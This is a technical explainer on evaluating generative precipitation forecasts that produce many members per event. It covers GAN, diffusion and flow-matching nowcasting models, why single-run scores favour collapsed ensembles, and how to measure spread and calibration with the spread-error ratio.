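# Evaluating generative forecasts that give many outputs for one event: spread, calibration, stability and physical plausibility

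## How a generative model produces many forecasts of one event

A generative forecasting model turns an observed past and a set of random numbers into a forecast. Running it again on the same past with new random numbers gives a different forecast. Weather researchers use such models mostly for rain. Some produce nowcasts, which are forecasts for the next few hours at most, usually from radar. Others do downscaling, which turns coarse weather or climate data into a fine-resolution map. Many are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces forecasts and a second tries to tell them from observations. Meteorologists have long had ways to score a single forecast map against what happened, but a model that returns a different map on every run also needs other tests.

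### One past, several futures

On the afternoon of 24 June 2019, the United Kingdom's weather radars recorded intense showers over eastern Scotland. The radar network measures the rain rate for every square kilometre every five minutes. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) used that afternoon as a test case for their model in *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*. The model took the four radar maps up to 16:15 as input and predicted the maps for the next 90 minutes.

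Two afternoons could produce the same four radar maps and then have different rain within the hour. Radar detects rain that is already there, but it does not measure the temperature and humidity of the surrounding air, which help determine whether a shower grows, dies or sets off another one beside it. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023) point out in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* that radar echoes are only a partial observation of the atmosphere.

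Better instruments would narrow the range of possible outcomes but not eliminate it, because small errors in the estimate of the current weather grow quickly. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this growth with Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. The storm tracks from its global weather model were scattered over a wide area seven days before landfall but lay close together one day before. Showers become unpredictable much sooner than typhoons. Zhang and colleagues put the limit for methods that only carry existing rain along with its motion at about one hour, and at features of about 20 km.

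An *event* is an observed past and the single future that followed it. The *lead time* is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes, so a map for 16:45 issued at 16:15 has a lead time of 30 minutes. A *member* is one output of the model for an event, made from one draw of random noise. The *ensemble* is the set of K members for the same event, and the *ensemble mean* is their average at each point. If five members give 0, 2, 3, 6 and 9 mm of rain per hour at one point, the ensemble mean there is 4 mm per hour. The mean map may not look like any member. For example, if each member has a compact shower in a different spot, the mean shows weak rain over the whole area.

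The *conditional distribution*, written P(future | past), is the set of probabilities of all possible futures given what was observed. In a perfect model, every member would be a random draw from it. GANs do not output these probabilities, so a user estimates them by counting members. If 7 of 20 members exceed 10 mm per hour over a town, the forecast probability is 35%. Since each member is a complete sequence of maps, the same counting works for the total rain over a river basin in 90 minutes. Ravuri and colleagues contrast this with earlier neural networks that gave each grid cell its own separate probabilities, which are not enough to calculate the probability for the whole basin.

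### How older ensembles get their variety

Forecasters made ensembles long before they had generative models. Numerical weather prediction starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and approximately solves the equations of its motion. Weather services run the calculation many times from slightly different starting states, and these differences grow, so the forecasts diverge. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble with 50 perturbed members. Numerical weather prediction works well for days ahead but poorly for the first two hours, partly because the simulation takes that long to settle.

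Nowcasters therefore turned to radar extrapolation. STEPS, and its widely used open implementation PySTEPS, first estimate a motion field from the recent radar maps by optical flow, a technique for finding how patterns have shifted between images. They then move the rain along that field. To get an ensemble they add random perturbations to the motion and to the intensity of the rain, with a new set for each member. The physics behind the method fits in one equation, which Zhang and colleagues give as

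∂x/∂t + (v · ∇)x = s

where x is the rain map, v the motion and s the local growth or decay.

In both of these older approaches, people decide where the randomness enters and how large it should be. In a generative model, training determines much more of this. The designers still choose the kind of noise, but whether a given draw shifts a shower, strengthens it or has no effect depends on what the network has learned from past events.

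### The conditional GAN

The generator is the network that makes the forecast. It takes the observed past x and a noise input z (a list of random numbers) and returns a forecast G(z; x). The same x and z always give the same forecast, so all the variety within an ensemble comes from z.

The discriminator is the second network. It receives either a forecast or the real observation and returns a score that should be high for observations and low for forecasts. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate forecasts from observations better and adjusting the generator so that its forecasts score higher. The part of the generator's training objective that depends on this score is the adversarial loss. A GAN is *conditional* when both networks also receive the observed past, so that the score reflects whether a rain map is a believable continuation of the earlier maps, rather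 than only whether it is believable on its own. After training, only the generator is needed. A forecaster who wants K members runs it K times, each with a new draw of noise.

The loss used to train the discriminator varies between models. In Zhang and colleagues' NowcastNet, the discriminator classifies inputs as real or fake, and a standard classification loss (cross-entropy) penalises its mistakes. Ravuri and colleagues use a hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − s) for an observation with score s and max(0, 1 + s) for a forecast with score s. An observation that scores 0.4 thus adds 0.6 to the loss, while a forecast that scores −1.5 adds nothing, so training the discriminator pushes the scores of observations above 1 and those of forecasts below −1. Many downscaling GANs use a Wasserstein loss, and their discriminator is called a *critic*. Training the critic widens the gap between its average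 score for observations and its average score for forecasts, with a penalty that keeps the score from changing too steeply between similar maps.

Adversarial training is attractive for rain forecasting because it produces sharp forecasts. A network that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which is blurry. A discriminator can easily distinguish a blurry forecast from a real radar map, so the adversarial loss pushes the generator towards sharper forecasts. However, the discriminator may score a realistic shower in the wrong county as highly as one in the right county.

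### DGMR, a worked example

The model that Ravuri and colleagues tested on the Scottish showers is DGMR ("deep generative model of radar"). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it with the Met Office, the British weather service. DGMR takes four radar frames covering the previous 20 minutes and produces 18 frames covering the next 90. Its noise input is an eight-layer grid of independent draws from a normal distribution, with 1/32 of the radar map's height and width. For the full British map of 1,536 by 1,280 cells, that is 48 × 40 × 8, or 15,360, random numbers. Each grid of noise determines all 18 frames of one member, and computing them takes a little over a second on a graphics processor.

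Training uses two discriminators. The spatial discriminator scores single frames, which discourages blur, while the temporal discriminator scores whole sequences, which discourages rain that jumps from one frame to the next. Only the temporal discriminator also receives the four past frames, so only it can detect a forecast that does not follow from them.

With these two losses and nothing else, DGMR was about as accurate as a forecast that the current radar map will simply stay as it is. The designers therefore added a penalty on the distance between the mean of six samples and the observation:

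L = average over all grid cells and frames of w(y) · |m − y|

Here y is the observed rain rate and m the mean of six members made from the same past. The weight w(y) is y + 1, capped at 24, so that heavy rain counts for more but a faulty radar value cannot dominate. (The published formula reads max(y + 1, 24), which does not fit the description of a weight clipped at 24. Zhang and colleagues, who reuse the weight, write it with a minimum, and that must be what the designers meant.) The generator's training then maximises

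spatial score + temporal score − 20 · L

Suppose the radar observed 5 mm per hour at one cell and the six members gave 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 3, which differs from the observation by 2. The weight is 6, so the cell contributes 12 to the average. Six identical members of 3 mm per hour would also contribute 12, because the formula uses only the members' mean. The formula can still affect how far the members spread, as the section on mode collapse discusses.

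DGMR was trained on British radar maps from 2016 to 2018, cut into about 1.5 million examples with extra weight on heavy rain. It drew wide attention, largely because Met Office meteorologists ranked its nowcasts above those of two competing methods in 89% of cases.

NowcastNet takes the same approach but adds a physical component. A first network, without noise input, implements the motion equation given above and predicts the rain at a scale of about 20 km. A conditional GAN then adds detail at 1 to 2 km, for lead times of up to three hours. The GAN's penalty compares the observation with the mean of four members, after coarsening both so that a small displacement adds little to the penalty. All members for an event share the same 20-km forecast from the first network, so the noise can change only the GAN's output.

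### Diffusion, flow matching and score training

GANs now have three main rivals for the same job.

*Diffusion models* learn to remove noise. In training, the designers add known amounts of noise to real maps, and the network learns to predict that noise. To forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the observed past. GenCast works this way. It forecasts global weather 12 hours ahead, then feeds the result back in to forecast the next 12 hours. It reaches 15 days after 30 of these forecasts, each starting from new noise.

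*Flow matching* trains a network to predict the direction of travel along a straight line from a sample of noise to a real map. To make a forecast, the model starts at a new noise sample and follows the predicted directions. Rectified flow is a closely related method.

*Score-trained models* produce two or more members for each training event and use a scoring rule for probability forecasts as the loss. The loss is lower when members are close to the observation and when they differ from one another. These models use no discriminator and do not remove noise gradually. As with a GAN, each forecast step takes a single pass through the network.

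The main practical difference between the families is that diffusion and flow models are more stable to train than GANs but slower to produce forecasts. They learn by plain regression, with no competing network to keep in balance, but they need repeated passes for every forecast. In *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation*, Rampal, Ward-Leikis and colleagues (2025) settled on 25 passes per map for their diffusion models, while their GANs needed one.

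### Where GANs remain in use

GANs no longer lead in nowcasting research. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) describes them as the field's early generation, limited by unstable training and by mode collapse (the failure to produce some or most of the possible outcomes), and calls diffusion models the state of the art. Diffusion nowcasting still uses some adversarial training. Many recent models first compress the radar maps with a separate network, which designers often train partly against a discriminator.

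Global forecasting systems also use diffusion and score-trained models. GenCast is a diffusion model, while its successor at Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2, is score-trained. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind presents the next generation of weather AI* reported that WeatherNext 2 can run hundreds of scenarios in under a minute on one chip. ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, is also score-trained. *Cost-Effective ECMWF AIFS Ensemble Inference for Subseasonal Forecasting in East Africa* (Koech, Kalladath and colleagues, 2026) describes work with AIFS ENS at the region's climate centre.

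Downscaling is less settled. Rampal and colleagues compared the model families on daily rainfall over New Zealand and found GANs competitive on most measures, although their members differed too little from one another. In East Africa, Cooper, Nath and colleagues use a conditional GAN to correct global rainfall forecasts in real time at a resolution of 10 km. It runs on laptops and can generate thousands of members with little computation, which helps weather services that have no supercomputer.

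At least one national weather service has put a GAN-based nowcast into operation. NowcastNet passed the China Meteorological Administration's operational review in July 2024 and was renamed Fenglei, according to *Breakthrough progress and scientific value of artificial intelligence in weather forecasting* (Bi and Dai, 2025). Dai is deputy director of China's National Meteorological Centre, which developed the system with Tsinghua University. *Two AI-powered echo forecasting systems arrive at the China Meteorological Administration*, in Meteorological Technology International, reported its use nationwide. Bi and Dai's claim that Fenglei is the first deep-learning nowcast in formal operation anywhere is doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues had written a year earlier that the administration already used another neural network, PredRNN, for operational nowcasting.

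It is unclear whether Fenglei is still a GAN. *China boosts AI forecasting for extreme weather events* (Sun, 2025) reports that the administration upgraded it in December 2025 from predicting radar echoes to predicting rainfall directly, but the announcement did not mention the architecture. South Korea's weather service also has a neural nowcast, NowAlpha, which predicts rain up to six hours ahead from two hours of radar data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Eyes and Ears of Forecasts*. But the service's primary nowcasting tool is still radar extrapolation, according to Ko, Kim and Nam in *Enhanced AI-Based Growth and Decay Rate Estimation for Radar Precipitation Nowcasting*.

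Generative forecasts are hard to test, whether they come from a GAN or a diffusion model, because each event has only one observed outcome to compare them with. The radar archive, for example, holds a single record of the rain that fell over eastern Scotland after 16:15 on 24 June 2019. Even if one of 20 forecast members matched that record closely, the other 19 might be futures that could easily have happened, near-copies of the first, or weather that could never occur.

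## Why the score of a single run misleads

The simplest way to test a generative forecast is to run the model once for each event and compare the output with the observation. Researchers often do this because most of the scores they know, which meteorologists call deterministic scores, compare one map with another. These scores work badly for a model that gives many outputs for one event, because a model that gives the same cautious map on every run can score better than one whose outputs follow the true probabilities exactly.

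### Two common scores

The *mean squared error* is the average, over all grid points, of (forecast − observation)². A lower value is better. Because the errors are squared, one error of 10 mm per hour counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 mm per hour.

The *critical success index* (CSI) depends only on whether the rain reaches a chosen threshold. A hit is a grid point where both the forecast and the observation reach it, a miss is a point where only the observation does, and a false alarm is a point where only the forecast does. With H hits, M misses and F false alarms,

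CSI = H / (H + M + F)

A perfect forecast has a CSI of 1, and a forecast without hits has a CSI of 0. The formula leaves out points that are dry in both the forecast and the observation, so correctly forecasting the large dry areas on most radar maps does not raise the score. Researchers usually add up the hits, misses and false alarms over all test events before calculating the CSI.

### The double penalty

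For example, a shower of 10 mm per hour might fall in box 4 of a row of ten boxes while the other nine stay dry. One forecast predicts a shower of the right intensity but puts it one box away, in box 5. It is wrong by 10 in two boxes, so its mean squared error is (100 + 100) / 10 = 20. A forecast of no rain at all is wrong in only one box and has an error of 10. A third forecast spreads the shower evenly over boxes 4 and 5, at 5 mm per hour in each, and has an error of (25 + 25) / 10 = 5.

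Most forecasters would call the displaced shower the most useful of the three forecasts, yet it has the worst score. Its error counts twice, as a miss in box 4 and as a false alarm in box 5. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. CSI has the same problem. With a threshold of 5 mm per hour, the displaced shower scores 0, the same as the dry forecast, while the smeared one scores 1/2 because it has one hit and one false alarm.

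Now suppose that, given the radar maps before the event, a shower in box 4 and a shower in box 5 are equally likely. Each member of a perfect generative model shows one of the two at random. Half the time it matches the observation and has an error of 0, and half the time it has an error of 20. Its average error is therefore 10, no better than forecasting a dry day every time. The smeared map has an error of 5 in either case, although it shows weather that never happens. A broken model that always puts the shower in box 4 also averages 10, so the single-run error cannot distinguish it from the perfect one.

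Forecasting too much rain can raise the CSI. Over many such events, with a threshold of 10 mm per hour, the perfect model's single members average half a hit, half a miss and half a false alarm per event, for a CSI of 1/3. A forecast of 10 mm per hour in both boxes always has one hit and one false alarm, for a CSI of 1/2. *AlignPre* (Yu, Lin and Li, 2026) derives the general rule. A change to a model raises its CSI exactly when it lowers M + κF, where M is the number of misses, F is the number of false alarms and κ is the model's CSI before the change. At a CSI of 0.3, a false alarm therefore counts less than a third as much as a miss, and forecasting rain raises the CSI wherever the probability of rain exceeds 0.3/1.3, or 23%.

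In one such case, they tuned a nowcasting model by reinforcement learning, using another team's reward, which combines CSI with measures of visual quality. The model's CSI rose from 0.305 to 0.316. It detected 49% of the observed rain above the thresholds, up from 39%, but false alarms rose from 56% to 62% of the rain it forecast.

### Why one draw has twice the error of the mean

The factor of two between the perfect member and the smeared map (10 against 5) holds for any conditional distribution with a finite variance. Let X be the rain that will fall at one point, m its mean given the observed past, and v its variance, which is the expected squared difference between X and m. A forecast of m has an expected squared error of v, the lowest possible for any single value.

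Let Y be a member drawn from the same distribution as X. Its error is Y − X = (Y − m) − (X − m). Once the past is fixed, Y and X are independent, because the model's random numbers have no connection with the weather. The cross term in the square therefore averages to zero, which leaves

E(Y − X)² = E(Y − m)² + E(X − m)² = v + v = 2v

The first v comes from the model's draw and the second from the weather's. Averaging P independent members shrinks only the model's part, to v/P, so the expected error of the average is

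v + v/P = v · (P + 1)/P

In the ten boxes, v averages 5 per box, so the mean of two members should have an error of 7.5. Both members match the observation a quarter of the time (error 0), both miss a quarter of the time (error 20), and they differ half the time (error 5), so the average error is indeed 7.5.

Dividing the error of one member by the error of the average gives the expected gain from averaging:

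2v ÷ [v · (P + 1)/P] = 2P/(P + 1)

This ratio is 1.33 for two members, 1.78 for eight and 1.94 for 32, and it approaches 2 as P grows. Engineers often express such ratios in decibels, as 10 · log₁₀ of the ratio, which gives a gain of 2.9 dB for 32 members.

Yu and colleagues make a related argument that applies to more than squared error. If an error measure scores each member separately, the model's expected error is an average over its members, and an average can't be lower than its smallest entry. Some single map therefore has an expected error no higher than the whole distribution's, so varying the members can't improve on returning that map every time.

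### Turning the result into a test of spread

Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2022), in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*, use the same formula to check whether a model's samples vary by the right amount. To see how this works, let the members have variance s², which need not equal v, and let their mean differ from the true mean m by b. The expected errors become

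one member: v + b² + s²

average of P members: v + b² + s²/P

If the members are all the same, s² is zero and averaging gains nothing. The gain is less than 2P/(P + 1) if the members vary too little and greater if they vary too much. For example, with s² four times v and no error in the mean, averaging 32 members would gain 6.5 dB instead of 2.9 dB. The test requires only the observations and a few members per event, but the errors must be averaged over many events before taking the ratio.

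Single-run scores are misleading because reducing s² in the first formula always lowers the error of a single member, even if the model has learned nothing new about the weather.

A bad model can pass the test. The gain is right whenever s² equals v + b², so a model whose mean is badly wrong can pass if its members vary enough to match. The test also measures only the total amount of variation, which means a generator that added random noise of the right strength to the ensemble mean would pass, although none of its maps would look like weather.

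### A collapsed GAN that won on single samples

Bendel and colleagues tested conditional GANs on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain, which involves no forecasting but illustrates the principle well. An MRI scan is faster if the scanner skips some measurements, but then many different images fit the data. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner collects about a quarter of the measurements. The collected measurements correspond to the observed past in a forecast, and each sample is one possible image.

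The team trained three GANs on 12,200 images, using essentially the same networks but different objectives. Their own objective includes a reward for variety. One of the other two, a design by Ohayon and colleagues, had collapsed, with a standard deviation among its samples about one fiftieth of that in Bendel's GAN (the section on mode collapse explains why). The team scored averages of 1 to 32 samples by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean squared error on a decibel scale, with higher values for smaller errors.

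| Samples averaged | Expected gain for true draws | GAN of Bendel and colleagues | Collapsed GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 36.96 dB | 39.44 dB |
| 2 | 1.25 dB | 38.14 dB | 39.46 dB |
| 4 | 2.04 dB | 38.84 dB | 39.46 dB |
| 8 | 2.50 dB | 39.24 dB | 39.47 dB |
| 16 | 2.75 dB | 39.44 dB | 39.47 dB |
| 32 | 2.88 dB | 39.55 dB | 39.47 dB |

On single samples, the collapsed GAN scored 2.48 dB better than the other GAN, which had about 1.8 times its squared error. Averaging 32 samples reversed the order, but the two scores were then nearly equal. The two GANs were about equally good at estimating the mean image, and almost the whole difference on single samples came from the variation in the other GAN's output.

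The gain of 2.59 dB for Bendel's GAN is close to the 2.88 dB expected of true draws, partly because the team adjusted the reward for variety during training until the gain from averaging eight samples on separate validation images approached the theoretical 16/9. At eightfold acceleration, however, the gain from 32 samples was 3.10 dB, which suggests slightly too much variation. Small deviations are only weak evidence of a mismatch, because the published figures average decibels over images, while the theory concerns average squared errors.

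The conditional Fréchet inception distance, which the team did not tune for, gives better evidence that the variety was worth having. It uses features from an image-recognition network to compare the distribution of generated images with that of real ones, given the measurements, and lower values are better. At fourfold acceleration, the distance was 1.54 for Bendel's GAN and 3.27 for the collapsed one. E2E-VarNet, a network that returns only one image per scan, had the best signal-to-noise ratio on single outputs (39.93 dB), but its distance was 6.99. However, the distance did not rank the models by variety alone. The third GAN had plenty of variation but visible artefacts, and its distance of 4.27 was worse than the collapsed GAN's.

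### Nowcasts tuned for hits

Two nowcasting studies from 2026 found the same conflict in models that are not GANs. Yu and colleagues first trained their flow-matching model, AlignPre, in the usual way on American radar data, to forecast 100 minutes from five past maps. They then trained it for one more pass through the data to reduce a smoothed count of misses and false alarms, calculated for one member at a time.

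As expected from the averaging argument, this second stage can destroy the ensemble. The team therefore added an anchor, which penalizes differences between the new model's output and the frozen original's at the last step of generation. They repeated the tuning with different anchor weights and tested each version on 7,220 radar sequences. In the table below, CSI is computed from one member and the other columns from four. The spread–error ratio, which the next section explains, should be 1. CRPS scores the whole forecast distribution, and lower values are better. Spread and CRPS are in the units of the radar data, which run from 0 to 255.

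| Version | CSI | Spread | Spread–error ratio | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.305 | 9.1 | 0.60 | 5.54 |
| Anchor weight 3.3 | 0.310 | 8.6 | 0.56 | 5.58 |
| Anchor weight 1.1 | 0.317 | 7.8 | 0.51 | 5.73 |
| Anchor weight 0.37 | 0.324 | 6.2 | 0.41 | 6.16 |
| No anchor | 0.333 | 1.1 | 0.07 | 7.52 |

Each time the team weakened the anchor, the CSI rose, the spread shrank and the CRPS got worse. Anyone choosing by CSI would have picked the version with no anchor, which had lost 88% of its spread and produced blurred maps. Its ensemble mean was no more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of about 17 in every version. The error of a typical single member, inferred from the published figures, still fell from about 18.9 to 17.2 because the members had moved closer to their mean.

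In the averaging test, four true draws should gain a factor of 1.6 from being averaged. The spreads and errors in the table correspond to about 1.2 before tuning and 1.003 without the anchor, so the original model's forecasts already varied too little. Yu and colleagues chose a weight of 1.1, which kept 85% of the original spread. That is a reasonable compromise for a team that wants a higher CSI, but it made the forecast probabilities slightly worse by CRPS.

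Wiese, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Just Weather Scoring*, tested a different way to raise the hits. Their diffusion model forecasts an hour of radar maps. They started it from a mixture of noise and the forecast of EarthFormer, a network that gives one map per event, instead of from pure noise. They varied the forecast's share of the mixture and made ten members for each of 512 test sequences. Small shares, up to 0.2, raised the CSI and the Heidke skill score, which also counts hits but corrects for those expected by chance. Calibration got worse at every share they tried. This is to be expected, because starting from the same forecast pulls all the members towards the same future.

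The team measured calibration with a reliability index, which is 0 when the observation is equally likely to fall anywhere among the sorted members. The model with the best CSI often did not have the best index. In an early experiment with four ways of choosing the noise levels for training, the one with the highest CSI (0.370) had by far the worst index (0.858). The team chose another, with a CSI of 0.347 and an index of 0.107. Among the published models compared on the same American data, FlowCast had the highest CSI (0.465) and the worst index (0.684).

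A higher CSI does not always come with worse calibration, though. Wiese and colleagues also tried guidance, a technique that runs the network with and without the observed past and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. On French radar data, guidance raised the CSI of their largest model from 0.296 to 0.345, while the reliability index went from 0.077 to 0.572. On the American data, it raised the CSI from 0.418 to 0.458 and barely changed the index, from 0.191 to 0.182. A team can't tell from the CSI whether calibration has changed, so it has to measure calibration separately.

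### Reporting traps

Once a model has many members, its authors must decide which map to score, and several common choices make the results hard to interpret.

One alternative to scoring a single run is to score the best of N members, the one closest to the observation. But forecasters can't use this member, because they don't know which one it is until the event is over. The score also improves with N for almost any model whose outputs vary. In the ten-box example, suppose a generator ignores the radar and puts the shower in a random box each time. Twenty members include the right box in 88% of events, so the average error of the best one is about 2.4, half the error of the conditional mean.

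Best-of-N scores can favour the wrong probabilities even when models are compared at the same N. Suppose the shower falls in box 4 with a probability of 90% and in box 5 with a probability of 10%. Five members from a perfect model miss the observed box in 5.9% of events, mostly because none of them shows the rarer outcome. A model that treats the two boxes as equally likely misses in only 3.1%, so it gets a better best-of-five score even though it would lead users to believe that the chance of rain in box 5 is 50%. A best-of-N score can show whether an ensemble ever contains the observed outcome, if N is reported, but it does not measure accuracy.

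Scoring the ensemble mean while displaying a single member is also misleading, because the reader sees a sharp map beside a low error and assumes that they belong together. In the MRI experiment, Bendel's GAN reached 39.55 dB only after averaging 32 samples. Those averages were smoother, but they scored worse than single samples on DISTS, a measure of visual difference from the true image (0.084 against 0.055; lower is better). Quoting 39.55 dB and 0.055 together would describe an image that the model never produced. Clear labels help readers avoid this confusion. In their case study of the Scottish showers, Ravuri and colleagues display one prediction per model beside a CRPS from four samples, and explain this in the caption.

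It is also unfair to compare a single sample from one model with another model's mean. This can easily happen when a generative model is compared with a network that minimises squared error, because that network's output is already an estimate of the mean. E2E-VarNet beat single samples from Bendel's GAN by almost 3 dB, but the average of 32 samples by only 0.4 dB.

Scoring one member instead of the ensemble mean can also reverse a ranking. Both nowcasting studies score EarthFormer and FREUD, a generative model, with the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two maps and is 1 for identical maps. FREUD scores higher, 0.784 against 0.776, when Wiese and colleagues compute the index from the ensemble mean, but lower, 0.749 against 0.786, when Yu and colleagues compute it from one member. Other differences between the two evaluations may contribute, but switching from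 the mean to one member should lower only the generative model's score, as it does here.

Even two ensemble means are not comparable if one averages more members. If the members are drawn from the true distribution of outcomes, the mean of four has an expected squared error 25% above the minimum, and the mean of 50 has one 2% above it. The larger ensemble's expected squared error would therefore be about 18% lower, even though the model is the same.

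Blurred forecasts can also score well because of the rules for empty cases. The false alarm ratio is the share of forecast events that did not happen, F/(H + F), and it is undefined when a model forecasts none. Yu and colleagues then set it to 0, the perfect value, which is the usual convention. At their highest threshold, networks that return one smooth map predicted no events at 10 to 14 of the 20 lead times, and so got a perfect ratio at each of these. Yu and colleagues warn that the ratio must be read together with the share of observed events that a model detects.

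### When the user needs one map

Public warnings, television bulletins and drainage models often need a single map, but a random member is rarely the right one to send. If the aim is a low squared error, the ensemble mean is the better choice. Its squared error is about half that of a random member when the members are draws from the true distribution of outcomes. A paper that uses the mean should report its score with the number of members, and show the mean map.

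The mean is a poor choice for heavy-rain warnings. In the ten boxes it shows 5 mm per hour in two places, so a warning with a threshold of 8 mm per hour would not go out, even though a shower of 10 is certain to fall in one of them. A map of the places where the probability of exceeding 8 mm per hour is above some limit works better. The limit depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If the user cares about absolute rather than squared errors, the best value at each point is the median of the members. Each of these maps is a legitimate product, and its developers can test it with a deterministic score that fits its purpose.

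Some users need a single member, for example to see what a realistic storm might look like or to run a flood model that performs poorly with smoothed rain. For them, closeness to the observed map is a weak test, because a plausible member can still differ from what happened. This test also leaves out much of what experts look for. In the DGMR study, forecasters clearly preferred some nowcasts to others with a similar CSI, as the section on physical plausibility discusses.

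A service that issues only one map and cares only about CSI could reasonably choose AlignPre without its anchor, because that version had the highest CSI of the five and the lost spread would not matter. But it would be a mistake to run that model four times and treat agreement between the maps as confidence, since the maps differed by about 1 unit while their mean was off by about 17 units.

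## Spread and forecast error

To detect false agreement like that of AlignPre without its anchor, a tester needs to know how far the members lie from each other and how far their mean lies from what happened. In a good ensemble, these two distances are nearly equal when averaged over many events.

### Measuring spread

The *spread* of an ensemble at one point is the standard deviation of its members. For K members x₁ to x_K with mean x̄,

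s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (x_K − x̄)²] / (K − 1)

and the spread is s. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K makes up for the fact that the members lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. For the five members of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 9 mm per hour in the first section, the mean is 4 and the squared deviations add up to 50. That gives s² = 12.5 and a spread of 3.5 mm per hour.

Another measure is the average distance between pairs of members. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, use it to track how forecasts that start almost alike separate in Lorenz '96, a small set of equations that imitates the chaos of the atmosphere. The distance grew exponentially at first, then levelled off once the forecasts were as far apart as unrelated states of the system. Squaring the distances makes this measure equivalent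 to the first one, because the average squared distance between two members is always 2s². The ten pairs among the five members above have an average squared distance of 25, twice their s² of 12.5.

Spread differs from visual diversity, which image researchers often measure by comparing the features that an image-recognition network finds in two pictures. These feature distances have no physical unit, so they can't be compared with a forecast error in millimetres per hour. Two ensemble members can also differ in texture while predicting the same rainfall for a town. Yu and colleagues use the feature distance LPIPS only to judge visual quality, and use CRPS to evaluate the ensemble.

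Spread is the variation among forecasts of the same event, so it excludes variation between events. A generator whose output doesn't depend on its noise input still produces different maps for different past conditions, so a large collection of its outputs looks varied. Kühbacher and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation by making 400 forecasts from each of 300 starting states. They calculate the variance among the 400 forecasts from each state, then average over the states. Pooling all the forecasts first would mix in the differences between starting states.

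Spread is the model's estimate of the uncertainty, and it can be too large or too small. A model that ignored the radar and drew each member from the weather of past Julys would have plenty of spread, but Leutbecher, in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, points out that such forecasts are reliable on average but too broad to be skilful. Some generative models have too much spread. In *RainAtlas*, Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared four of them on downscaling hourly rain in the United States, Europe and East Asia. One, a consistency model (a relative of diffusion models that can produce a map in a single step), was slightly overdispersed and exaggerated the heaviest rain.

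### Why the error sets the right amount

The ensemble members and the observation are *exchangeable* if swapping the observation with any member would leave their joint statistics unchanged. A perfect model has this property, which determines how large the error of the ensemble mean should be.

Let σ² be the expected value of s². Two members then have an expected squared difference of 2σ². By exchangeability, so do a member and the observation y. For any set of numbers,

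average of (xᵢ − y)² = (x̄ − y)² + (1 − 1/K) · s²

The expected value of the left side is 2σ², which leaves

expected (x̄ − y)² = 2σ² − (1 − 1/K) · σ² = σ² · (1 + 1/K)

This is the formula derived in the previous section for independent draws at one point. Fortin and colleagues proved it in 2014 using only exchangeability, a weaker assumption that allows the uncertainty to differ from one event to the next.

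With four members and σ = 2 mm per hour, the expected squared error is 4 × 1.25 = 5, so the root-mean-square error is 2.24 mm per hour. Dividing the spread by this error gives 0.89, even though the ensemble is perfect, because the mean of only four members is itself a little off. Multiplying by √(1 + 1/4), or 1.118, brings the result to 1. The *spread–error ratio* includes this correction:

ratio = √[ (1 + 1/K) · average s² / average (x̄ − y)² ]

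An ensemble with a ratio below 1 is underdispersed, and one with a ratio above 1 is overdispersed.

Leutbecher advises correcting for ensemble size when there are 20 members or fewer. At 50 members, the correction changes the ratio by only 1%. Some papers calculate the variance by dividing by K instead of K − 1, so the correction becomes √((K + 1)/(K − 1)), as in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026). Without this correction, a perfect ensemble would have a ratio of 0.90 with ten members and 0.77 with four.

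Published ratios also differ in form. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) subtracts the average s²/K from the squared error instead of multiplying the variance. A perfect ensemble still gets 1, but other values shift slightly. *Scale-Recursive Rectified Flows for Few-Step Precipitation Ensembles* (2026) inverts the fraction and omits the square root, so a value of 4 there corresponds to a ratio of 0.5.

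Adding members does little for a model with too little spread, because the expected value of s² does not depend on K. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports a ratio of about 0.43 for a radar nowcasting model with 16 members, and suggests larger ensembles as one possible improvement. More members would make the mean only slightly more accurate, and even an infinite number would leave the uncorrected ratio at about 0.43.

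### Averaging over events

The formula averages variances before taking the square root, and the order matters. Suppose half of all days are calm, with a spread of 1 mm, and half are stormy, with a spread of 7 mm, and that a large ensemble has the correct spread on both. The root-mean-square error over all days is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5 mm. The formula also gives a spread of 5 mm, so the ratio of spread to error is 1. Averaging the two spreads directly gives 4 mm and a ratio of 0.8, so the ensemble would wrongly appear to have too little spread.

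*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of river-flow forecasts, uses Jensen's inequality to explain why the average of the standard deviations is lower than the square root of the average variance, unless all the variances are equal. Averaging the ratios of spread to error for individual events would be worse, because the ratio becomes very large when the forecast mean is close to the observation.

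### Bias and observation error

The ratio compares spread with the whole error, including parts that have nothing to do with spread. If the ensemble mean is too high or too low by b on average, and the measurements have an independent error with variance o², then the expected squared error of an otherwise perfect ensemble is

σ² · (1 + 1/K) + b² + o²

In the example with four members and σ = 2, a bias of 1 mm per hour raises the squared error from 5 to 6 and lowers the ratio to 0.91. A measurement error with a standard deviation of 1 mm per hour lowers it further, to 0.85. Neither reduction comes from too little spread, so adding noise to the members would not correct the cause.

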